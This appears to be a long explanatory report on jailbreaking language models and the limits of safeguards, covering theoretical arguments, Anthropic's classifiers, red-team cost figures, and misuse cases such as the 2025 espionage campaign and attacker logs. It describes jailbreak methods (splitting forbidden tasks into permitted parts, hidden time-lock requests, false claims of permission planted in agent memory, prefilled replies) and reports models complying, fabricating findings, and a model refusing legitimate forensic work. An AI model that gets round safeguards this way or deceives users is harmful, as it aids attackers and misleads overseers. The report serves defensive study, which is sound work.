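1. A model's output is a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊. The bad component's share, α, may be tiny but is above zero.
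2. The bad component behaves badly whatever text comes before.
3. The two components write differently. On average, each sentence from the bad component is more likely under that component than under the good one, by a factor of at least e^β.
4. A model's predictions depend on its prompt, so a prompt that resembles the bad component's writing increases that component's share.
5. Therefore some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad component.

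The proof is an application of Bayes' rule. After a prompt of n sentences typical of the bad component, the odds that the model continues in the same way are roughly

[α / (1 − α)] × e^(βn)

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence is ten times as likely under the bad component. Six sentences make the odds even, and eight make them 100 to 1. If better training reduced α to one in a billion, the attacker would need only three more sentences.

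Some common precautions force an attacker to write more but don't stop the attack. If the developer adds a system prompt that encourages good behavior, the attack length that guarantees success grows in proportion to the system prompt's length. If the developer generates several replies and shows only the best, the required length grows with the logarithm of the number of replies. In a conversation, the attacker has to write more in total than in a single prompt, because the model's own polite replies counteract the attack.

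Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat, a small open-weight model. Nobody knows how to extract a "bad component" from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used its writing as the prompt. The original model began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to the theory's prediction, but disagreeable remarks are much easier to produce than instructions for a weapon.

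The second premise is the most doubtful. A model with a fixed 1 percent chance of misbehaving in each sentence, whatever came before, would sometimes misbehave, but no prompt could make it worse. A component that misbehaved for n sentences in a row could have a share of at most 0.01ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the theorem would not apply. The theorem applies to models in which misbehaviour makes further misbehaviour more likely. Many-shot jailbreaking, in which examples of harmful answers make another one more likely, suggests that real models partly behave this way. Training a model to recover after it has started a harmful answer, as Qi and colleagues did, should make the premise less true.

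The theorem also covers only the model, not any separate classifier around it. A strict limit on prompt length could in principle block the attack, as Wolf and colleagues point out, although users now expect to submit whole books. Their way of finding the prompt requires a model that already misbehaves. An attacker who has one can ask it for the forbidden answer, so the attack is useful only if the protected model is more capable.

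### Forbidden results from permitted parts

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters instead of training. It defines a filter as a rule that passes text in a permitted set and replaces everything else with something harmless, such as a refusal.

One argument about the limits of safeguards uses Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. It implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will do something forbidden. A filter therefore cannot recognize all malicious software. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, though detecting malicious software is difficult in practice too.

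Another argument is that a model can reply in a code that the user can read but the filter cannot. Any text could be a forbidden one in code, so a filter that had to block every such text would have to block everything. The argument depends on the model applying the code accurately and on the filter checking only the reply. A filter that also checks the request may detect the instructions for the code.

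Their broadest argument needs no code. A forbidden text w can be written as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where e₁ to eₙ are parts that the policy permits and S is the way they fit together. The argument assumes that the user knows S and can request each part in a separate conversation, so that the filter never sees them together. It follows that a filter can judge every text correctly and still let the user assemble the forbidden one. Glukhov and colleagues credit Isaac Asimov with a similar loophole. In one of his stories, several robots that may not harm people each perform an innocent-looking task, and together they poison someone.

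The assumption that the user knows S limits the danger. Someone who can ask for each fold of a paper hat in the right order hardly needs the model. In the extreme case, a user could request a forbidden text letter by letter, but only if they already knew the text. The danger is greater when the plan is common knowledge but the parts are difficult, as with software whose overall design is familiar but whose components take skill to write. A model may also explain the plan if the question sounds innocent.

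Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and rely more on access controls and user monitoring. Account monitoring might catch this kind of assembly, although an attacker can open several accounts. The argument also does not establish how much skill and time the assembly takes, which can vary enormously between forbidden tasks.

### Filters weaker than the model

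A developer might hope that a small, fast filter could control a large model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, give a cryptographic argument against relying on this:

1. The filter is outside the model and cannot read its internal workings.
2. The filter runs much faster than the model. If it were equally powerful, the developer could use it in the model's place.
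3. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that take little time to make but a long, predictable time to solve, even with many computers working at once.
4. An attacker can hide a request inside such a puzzle and disguise the puzzle as an ordinary prompt.
5. Therefore there can be a model whose harmful prompts no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

The best-known puzzle uses repeated squaring. For example, a solver might have to start with 3 and square ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The answer is 4. A solver who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 3 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a theorem in number theory lets the solver replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 3⁴ is 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. With numbers hundreds of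 digits long, only the puzzle's maker knows the factors, and everyone else has to do all the squarings. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and read the request, but a faster filter has to decide before it could finish the squarings.

Ball and colleagues conclude that such a model can exist, not that any commercial model is like this. They admit that their model is contrived, since it searches for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds in them. But they argue that flaws in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network. A milder version of the problem already exists, because capable models can read encodings that simple filters cannot.

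They also prove a result about filters on replies that holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. It assumes that harm can be very hard to recognize from the text. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain customers. Weapon instructions are usually easier for an expert to recognize, so the result seems less relevant to most jailbreaks.

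A developer can avoid the argument by rejecting either of its first two premises. A safeguard can read the model's internal activations, and a developer can run a slow, powerful filter on the small share of traffic that looks suspicious. Anthropic's newer classifiers read activations and partly use this selective filtering.

### From impossible to expensive

None of these proofs shows how much time or money an attack would take. Testing laboratories rate some safes by how many minutes they resist a skilled burglar with tools, and nobody expects a safe to resist forever. A developer can set a similar goal for how long a model should resist attack.

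The comparison with safes is flawed because opening one safe does not open every other safe of the same design. Suppose finding a universal jailbreak takes $20,000 of work, which would deter most people from looking for one. If the finder publishes it and 10,000 people use it, the search has cost $2 per user. A high cost therefore protects the public only if the developer also notices the jailbreak and fixes the weakness before many people can use it.

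### Defence in layers

Companies combine safety training, classifiers and monitoring because each sometimes fails. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) compares the combination to slices of Swiss cheese, in which a hole in one slice usually lies over a solid part of the next. If three layers each miss 10 percent of attacks and their mistakes are independent, 0.1 percent (0.1³) of attacks get through, but if all three miss the same attacks, 10 percent do.

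Another layer thus helps more when its mistakes differ from those of the existing layers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. A detector that read the model's internal activations agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the detector with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and required less computation.

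Several layers can also raise the jailbreak tax, because the attacker has to hide the answer from the classifier as well as get the model to give it. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2 percent of a set of difficult science questions right, but its score fell to 49 and 32.3 percent under two attacks of this kind. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that someone could find a way to hide answers that lowers the model's accuracy less.

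Most research on jailbreaks has tested models without any filters around them. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreaks against the whole pipeline, including filters on requests and replies. Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter, so earlier success rates probably exaggerate how well those techniques would work on a finished product. But a company that ran all the filters would also get all their false alarms, and Xin and colleagues found that the filters still needed a better balance between catching attacks and allowing harmless requests.

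*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 15 defences against 19 attacks. No single defence was always best, but good combinations stopped many attacks with little loss of usefulness. Its tests of models without these defences also show that safety training works unevenly. With up to five attempts per request, prompts using the famous DAN and AIM characters succeeded on no more than 1 percent of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, less often than asking plainly. With up to 36 attempts, an attack that disguised the request succeeded on 98 percent of requests to GPT-4o and 60 percent of those to Claude Sonnet 4.

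These studies mainly tested known techniques, and published defences have often failed against attackers who adapt to them.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The most thoroughly documented layer is a pair of classifiers from Anthropic, one that checks requests and one that checks replies. To train them, Sharma and colleagues write a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they call a constitution, and use a language model to generate sample requests and replies from it. They then use programs to translate, reword and disguise many of the samples. The reply classifier gives a new score after every token and stops the text as soon as the score is too high. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list, generates new samples and retrains both classifiers.

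Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the work, reports that 183 people actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at about 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

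One entry looked successful at first. The classifier had recognized the harmful reply, but a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens before the text stopped. Developers should therefore test the whole product as well as the classifier.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic tested an improved version of the classifiers on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, and the share that succeeded fell from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The classifiers required 23.7 percent more computing power. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations.

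In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge. The safeguards held for five days. On the last two days, four participants got past all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic argues that the demo was easier to break than a real product. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a real product it could update them in response to attacks. Both points are reasonable, though a criminal could also spend more than a week trying.

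### The second generation

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its reply to get past a classifier that checked the reply without the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which checks each reply together with the request.

This improved security but increased computing costs by 50 percent. To save money, they arranged the checks in two stages. A cheap classifier read everything and sent suspicious exchanges, about 10 percent of the traffic, to a better one. Most of the cheap classifier's errors therefore lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

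The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the model's internal activations. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. In an example that Cunningham and colleagues give for another model family, a probe needs about 20,000 times fewer calculations per token than even a small separate classifier. They trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word would not stop a harmless reply. If the probe's score is high, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

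final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares the four designs. A "serious jailbreak" is one that got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Attempts per serious jailbreak found | Computing cost (original = 100) | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 53,000 | 100 | 0.073 |
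| Exchange classifier | 113,000 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 114,000 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The reduction in extra computing is impressive. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1 percent for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The improvement in security is less certain. In about 1,736 hours of red-teaming, attackers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the original design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The tests also used different models and, in some cases, different questions and rewards.

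The time needed to find a jailbreak is another measure of security. Testers found four universal jailbreaks of the original pair and reported that each took 27 hours on average. They found one for the exchange classifier after 100 hours. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the two classifiers used in stages, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system during its tests, though one person found the serious jailbreak in only 30 hours.

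### How current models hold up

Tests on the newest models show large differences between companies. In its July 2026 comparison of four models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Developing an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every subject tested cost $58, and $24 was enough for cyber attacks alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would probably cost more than $14,000.

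These prices are for one method. FAR.AI combined mostly public techniques into about 1,500 attacks, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in the episode that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. An attacker who revised each attempt after a refusal might do better. For some models, choosing techniques with expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A skilled attacker might therefore be able to spend less than $14,000.

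A model that withstood attacks in July may not withstand later ones, as the experts' success against Anthropic's two-stage classifiers shows. Davies reported that the team at the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every frontier model it tested, including GPT-5 in 2025, but added that developers had made the attacks significantly harder.

A model can resist universal jailbreaks and still occasionally give a forbidden answer. The security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 1.4 percent of attempts to get help with chemical weapons and 2.9 percent of those for biological weapons. The figures were 2.3 and 3.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7 and 6.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a red-teaming contest with 24 models that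 month, the rate ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

If a safeguard fails on 1.4 percent of attempts, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At a failure rate of 5.7 percent, the chance is about 95 percent. A complicated attack would need many such successes.

This helps explain how GPT-5.6 Sol could resist FAR.AI's universal attacks yet refuse only 59 percent of requests in OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests. The product also has safeguards other than refusal.

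FAR.AI argues that public safety depends largely on the available model with the weakest safeguards, since an attacker who fails with one model can try another. Someone who wants help that both Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 could provide has little reason to spend $14,000 on Fable 5 when $58 is enough for Grok 4.5. Fable 5's stronger safeguards therefore matter most for abilities that its competitors lack.

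### The cost of refusing too much

A classifier scores each exchange and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks, but it also blocks more harmless requests from students, doctors and programmers. A model that refused every request would resist every attack, so a claim about security means little without a figure for how often harmless requests are refused.

Anthropic describes the second-generation system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the original system's 0.38 percent. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran the original design themselves, it refused 0.073 percent of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two designs just before it.

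A low average refusal rate across all traffic can hide a much higher rate for a few people. If the overall rate were 0.05 percent and every refusal fell on the 1 percent of exchanges that concern chemistry or biology, the refusal rate there would be 5 percent. Someone who asked 20 such questions a day would get about one refusal a day. This example is only an illustration, but Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

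Much of this burden can be unnecessary, as Fable 5 shows. Its safeguards pass blocked requests to a less capable model, and at first they did this for many ordinary questions about health and biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's tests. People asking about their lab results or studying biology should be among those who benefit most.

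How much over-refusal is acceptable depends on what a missed attack could do. Blocking a thousand harmless questions might be reasonable if it stops one biological attack, but would be absurd if it only stops one insult. Developers also have to weigh the good that the blocked answers would have done, such as helping a programmer fix a dangerous flaw. Passing blocked requests to a weaker model reduces the harm of each mistaken block, because the user still gets an answer. Checking the identity of professionals can reduce it further, because the developer can then relax a safeguard for a hospital laboratory without relaxing it for everyone.

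## Why wider use of language models raises the stakes

Better safeguards lower the chance that a jailbreak works, but the total harm also depends on how many people try and on what a jailbroken model can do for them. A common argument runs as follows:

1. More people have access to language models than before.
2. Models can do more, so a jailbreak gives an attacker more.
3. Models now act through tools as well as write.
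4. Many applications rest on the same few models, so one weakness reaches all of them.
5. So the harm from jailbreaks will grow unless safeguards improve at least as fast.

The conclusion follows from a simple product:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If attempts tripled and the harm per success doubled, the chance of success would have to fall to a sixth of its old level to keep total harm constant. The argument therefore depends on attempts and harm per success rising, not only on chatbots becoming more popular.

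### More users

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by early December, including over 100 million paying users. OpenAI gave the later figures at a press briefing, which Bloomberg reported and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* summarized. In July the company said its models reached more than two million businesses, according to CTV News.

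It is much harder to estimate how many of these people want to do harm. If one weekly user in 100,000 wanted help with a serious crime, that would be 12,000 people out of 1.2 billion. But criminals who wanted a chatbot have been able to use one since 2022, and people who started later may be less inclined to misuse it, so doubling the number of users probably doesn't double the number of attackers.

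Wider use produces more rare failures even if the failure rate stays the same. OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's harassment policy. At that rate, if 1.2 billion people each sent one message, the model would give about 103,000 forbidden replies. Most of these would not be jailbreaks, but a safeguard that failed just as rarely under attack would also fail more times as attempts increased.

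### More capable models that can act

A jailbroken chatbot in 2023 produced only text, so a user who got forbidden instructions from it still had to follow them. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by using tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line. A jailbroken agent with a login for a supplier's website could order materials in bulk, check that they had shipped and correct the address if they had not.

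Such agents are now consumer products. In December 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide access to "dots", assistants that take on continuing tasks without waiting for a prompt. Dots are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. They can sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), and a separate feature called Wallet completes purchases that the user approves.

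Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, had more than 5 million weekly users in June, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By October, Codex and ChatGPT for Work together had over 40 million, according to 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese news report. The difference between these figures doesn't measure growth in the use of agents, because they cover different products and the Codex desktop app became the new ChatGPT desktop app in July.

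In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report that more than 10 percent of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who set at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. These are estimates of what users asked for, and an agent may fail at such a task, but they show that people now trust agents with long pieces of work.

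A jailbreak is more dangerous when the model can take actions. The attacker needs less skill and patience because the agent carries out the steps. A refusal can also come too late, since an agent that stops at the tenth step has already taken nine. Agents can also retry failed steps. If each step has a 90 percent chance of success, an agent has a 12 percent chance of completing 20 steps. If it can tell when a step has failed and make one more independent attempt, the chance per step rises to 99 percent and the chance of completing all 20 rises to 82 percent.

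An agent is also limited to the accounts it has credentials for. Requiring the owner to approve purchases protects the owner when the agent makes a mistake or follows an injected prompt. It doesn't protect other people when the owner is the attacker, because the owner will approve the purchases.

### A benchmark of harmful agent tasks

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether safety training for conversation carries over to agents. The benchmark has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task requires several steps, and the tools are simulated so that no one is hurt. A grading program gives partial credit for the steps the agent completes, and a refusal normally earns nothing, so the score depends on the agent's competence as well as its willingness.

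Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o scored 48.4 percent and refused 48.9 percent of the tasks. A simple chatbot jailbreak adapted for agents raised its score to 72.7 percent and cut refusals to 13.6 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far more cautious without the jailbreak, scoring 13.5 percent, but the same method raised its score to 68.7 percent. Both models are long out of date, and the simulated tools made the tasks easier than real crimes. Even so, models that would refuse to describe a crime sometimes carried one out when asked plainly, and the jailbroken agents remained competent enough to finish much of the work.

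### A few models under many applications

An insurer's help desk, a tutoring app and a programming tool may all send their requests to the same model. A jailbreak that works on that model may work on all three products. The flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, affected many programs in the same way.

When many applications share a model, they can all fail at once, even if the average number of failures does not rise. Suppose 1,000 applications each have a 1 percent chance of being open to a new jailbreak in a given week. If their weaknesses are independent, about ten will be open in a typical week. If they all use one model and have exactly the same weaknesses, the average is still ten, but none is open in about 99 weeks out of 100. In the remaining week, attackers can target all 1,000 before anyone can respond.

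When many applications share a model, its developer can repair them all at once by repairing the model. Applications on the same model can also differ in their safeguards, because an operator can add a classifier, limit the subjects an application covers or withhold tools. A jailbreak of a tutoring app, for example, achieves little if the app can only display text.

Figures for how many applications depend on each model are scarce, so the usual substitute is the market for consumer chatbots, although it measures something else. Fortune (2026) reports estimates from the data company Apptopia that ChatGPT's share of chatbot app use fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent. Their combined share fell from about 84 percent to about 70 percent. By this measure, dependence on a few models is real but falling. Competition offers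 less protection than one might infer from these shares, because some jailbreaks that work on one company's model also work on another's.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Actual misuse tests the argument better than market figures do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organizations' computers. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

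The attackers posed as employees of genuine security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. They also built software that split each attack into small technical tasks, which looked legitimate individually, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic's policy forbids such attacks and Claude's training was meant to prevent them, so this was a jailbreak under the four conditions. It exploited the fact that Claude could not check who its users were and received each task without the plan behind it.

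Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In attacks Anthropic had described a few months earlier, people still directed the operations closely.

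Claude provided the group with labour more than secret knowledge. The group relied mainly on free, widely available security tools, which its own software connected to Claude. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public. The attackers therefore had to check everything, which slowed them down.

The sustained activity eventually alerted Anthropic, which investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. Monitoring worked where a safeguard on individual requests had failed, but only after some intrusions had succeeded.

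### What attackers type

Another kind of evidence comes from the attackers' own computers. Agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save a log of the user's prompts, and some criminals accidentally left their logs exposed online. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the networking company Cisco's threat-intelligence group, published an analysis of some of these logs and related files.

Talos found that attackers most often told the model they had permission, and it complied without verifying the claim. Talos found no elaborate encodings or sophisticated tricks, and many criminals apparently needed only this claim, not the meaningless strings or prompts with hundreds of examples that researchers had studied for years. Some attackers said they owned the equipment, while others described the work as a hacking competition or a search for flaws that a company had offered to pay for. Some wrote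 their claim of permission into the agent's saved memory, so that it applied to every later session. Others split a project into parts or described it in neutral words.

In one case, the operator of a bulk-mail system planned to write to millions of addresses, and the model objected that the messages were deceptive. The operator replied that the addresses came from users of an old website he owned. The model reversed its judgement and invented an explanation for file names that pointed to other companies. Talos found evidence that contradicted the operator's claim, including public complaints about the site from 2009 to 2011.

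Refusals sometimes came too late. A person with little programming knowledge asked a model for software to flood websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model built it and began to object only when the person appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, by which time the basic software worked. The objections still had some effect, because the person had to argue with the model to get further repairs.

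The models helped skilled people more than novices. Novices produced software that roughly worked but could not improve it, while experts built systems that searched for unknown flaws with little supervision. One French-speaking operator of moderate ability used AI to turn public research on React2Shell, a serious web-software flaw, into a tool for stealing passwords and other credentials. The tool had a list of 9,180 internet hosts and collected data from 54, about 0.6 percent. In another case, an agent tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. These cases support the premise that more capable models increase the danger, but they don't suggest that a jailbreak turns anyone into an expert.

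Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) also reports that some attackers appeared to use stolen business accounts. This makes account bans a weaker safeguard, because a ban locks out the victim and the attacker can steal another account. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios he had hoped for more protection, but models are "in a tough spot" because some people do this work for a living.

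### The limits of misuse reports

Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. It suggests that its findings probably reflect behaviour across leading models, but it could not observe any use the attackers made of other models. It also cannot easily count the misuse it fails to detect. Its report omits the attackers' prompts and the victims' names, so outsiders have little means of checking how much of the work Claude did.

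Talos can see several companies' products, but only through people careless enough to expose their files. More careful attackers may use subtler jailbreaks and leave no logs. The finding that plain claims were enough therefore describes only the people Talos caught and does not show that advanced jailbreaks are rare. Talos also gives no count of the logs or the people behind them, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from its statement that most actors persuaded the models.

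Some of the people in the logs who said they were doing security tests may have been telling the truth. Talos says it is hard to tell whether someone describing a test has a client or has invented one. One Brazilian operator kept test spreadsheets and had a report in a security company's name, but he also attacked shared servers after acknowledging that they did not belong to his target. A reader with the complete conversation could not tell whether he was authorized, and the model usually had less information.

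The recovered files can also show that a criminal used AI, but they cannot establish on their own that AI made the crime possible. Talos found a large operation that secretly used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Its operator constantly asked an AI to manage his servers, but the conversations did not show that the AI helped create the mining software.

Anthropic and Talos both sell products that such reports help to promote. Anthropic concludes that defenders need AI, and Talos concludes that companies need their own protections. These commercial interests are a reason to want independent evidence, though reporting the misuse of its own model is also embarrassing for Anthropic. The reports also have practical value. Anthropic writes that its analysis of attackers' behaviour led it to update Claude's classifiers and the probes that look for signs of high-risk activity.

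### Whether jailbreaks make the difference

Much of the information that models are meant to withhold is available elsewhere, so it is often reasonable to say that jailbreaking a chatbot adds little danger when it only repeats what a search engine would supply. This argument is weaker for agents, which can also do the work of using the information. Everyone could read the research on React2Shell, but someone still had to turn it into working software and run it against thousands of hosts. If an agent does a week of that work in an afternoon, it saves the attacker most of a week, even though all the information was public.

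Another objection is that much misuse needs no jailbreak. Malware called PROMPTSTEAL, which Google describes as the first it has seen querying a language model in a live operation, uses a model on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to write commands for collecting system information and copying documents. An administrator might request the same commands to make a backup. A user who lies about having permission may not be jailbreaking the model either, if the policy is for the model to believe plausible claims.

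This objection limits the argument more than the previous one does. Even safeguards that blocked every disguised request would not stop harmless-looking ones, which require identity checks, monitoring or protection at the target. The objection also means that the number of AI-assisted crimes does not measure the number of jailbreaks. But the espionage campaign and many of the Talos cases depended on getting past a model's refusals, so jailbreaks still account for part of the danger.

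Defenders also benefit from these abilities. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence from the espionage campaign. Talos found an apparently legitimate researcher who had used AI to produce more than 40 documented findings for a company that had invited such work. If defenders find and repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, more capable models could reduce total harm despite some successful jailbreaks.

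Defenders benefit only if they can use the models when they need them. In July 2026, during a breach at Hugging Face, the company's main cloud-based model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response. Cisco Talos calls this disadvantage a "safety penalty", since attackers can choose models without such restrictions. Defenders also have to repair every important system, because an attacker needs only one that is unrepaired. It is unclear from the evidence here which side gains more overall, and the answer may differ between subjects. Defenders can fix a software flaw in days, but they have no comparable way to make people resistant to a new disease.

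### Open-weight models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

An attacker who meets a refusal can switch models, so safeguards that work on one model may not prevent the attack. Talos observed a Spanish-speaking operator who spent considerable time trying to get a model to attack apps on the messaging service Telegram. When it kept refusing, he moved to an "uncensored" model, which complied immediately. The agent he built went on to copy a database with records of more than 1,300 users.

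Attackers can also retrain a model to remove its refusals. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that this worked on DeepSeek R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open-weight model, and on closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune. Those companies can at least inspect the training data or withdraw the fine-tuning service.

Retraining may not even be necessary. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) describes FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When asked plainly, the model refused every test request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The researchers then tried three jailbreaks through DeepSeek's official API, without altering the weights.

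| Jailbreak | Success rate (%) | Attacker's time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for the previous model, unchanged | 100 | 15 |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6 | 45 |
| Start of the reply supplied by the attacker | 99.6 | 150 |

The last of these relies on the weakness that Qi and colleagues had found in small models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken, so the jailbreak tax offered little protection. Struppek and colleagues do not report the number of requests or how they judged success. Both can change the success rate, but no plausible correction would make these safeguards look strong.

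The success of the old jailbreak is particularly worrying. Somebody had posted it on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the successor. DeepSeek could block it on its own service with a classifier or a new version of the model, but it cannot repair the copies that other people have downloaded. A published jailbreak will work on those copies for as long as people keep them.

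Safeguards on a closed model can keep a dangerous ability from the public only until an open-weight model acquires it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 and found its abilities about eight months behind the frontier. If a dangerous ability followed the same timetable, good safeguards on a closed model that acquired it in January would delay public access until about September.

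The eight-month delay is useful if defenders act during it. Software companies, for example, could use the closed model to find and repair flaws in their products before attackers have anything comparable. The delay may help much less with weapons that are hard to defend against. The estimate is an average across many tests, so open-weight models could be further behind on a particular dangerous skill, or already level. Running a large model privately takes expensive hardware, though an attacker can rent it or use another company's service.

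The weakest-model argument of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also applies to open-weight models, which no company controls. Safeguards on closed models are still useful because they delay misuse, and keeping a model closed also lets its developer observe attackers. Anthropic could detect the 2025 espionage campaign because every request passed through its computers. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the victims might still have noticed the intrusions, but no developer would have seen the requests or been able to close the group's account.

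## Harm with and without an attacker, and who answers for it

Attackers cause only part of the harm that language models can do. A model's answer to an ordinary question can also be false or demeaning, and a perfect defence against jailbreaks would not prevent that. Whether there was an attacker affects who should answer for the harm. A criminal who jailbreaks a model to commit fraud is clearly to blame, even if the developer shares the blame. When a patient asks a model about a dose and the answer is wrong, nobody intended harm, so people look first to the companies that built and sold the product.

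### The concerns of 2021

Two papers from before ChatGPT set out most of the ethical concerns people still raise about language models. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) distinguished harms that arise when people deploy models "without malicious intent" from harms that involve "bad actors". They cited a case with no bad actor, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation system turned "good morning" in his Arabic Facebook post into "attack them" in Hebrew.

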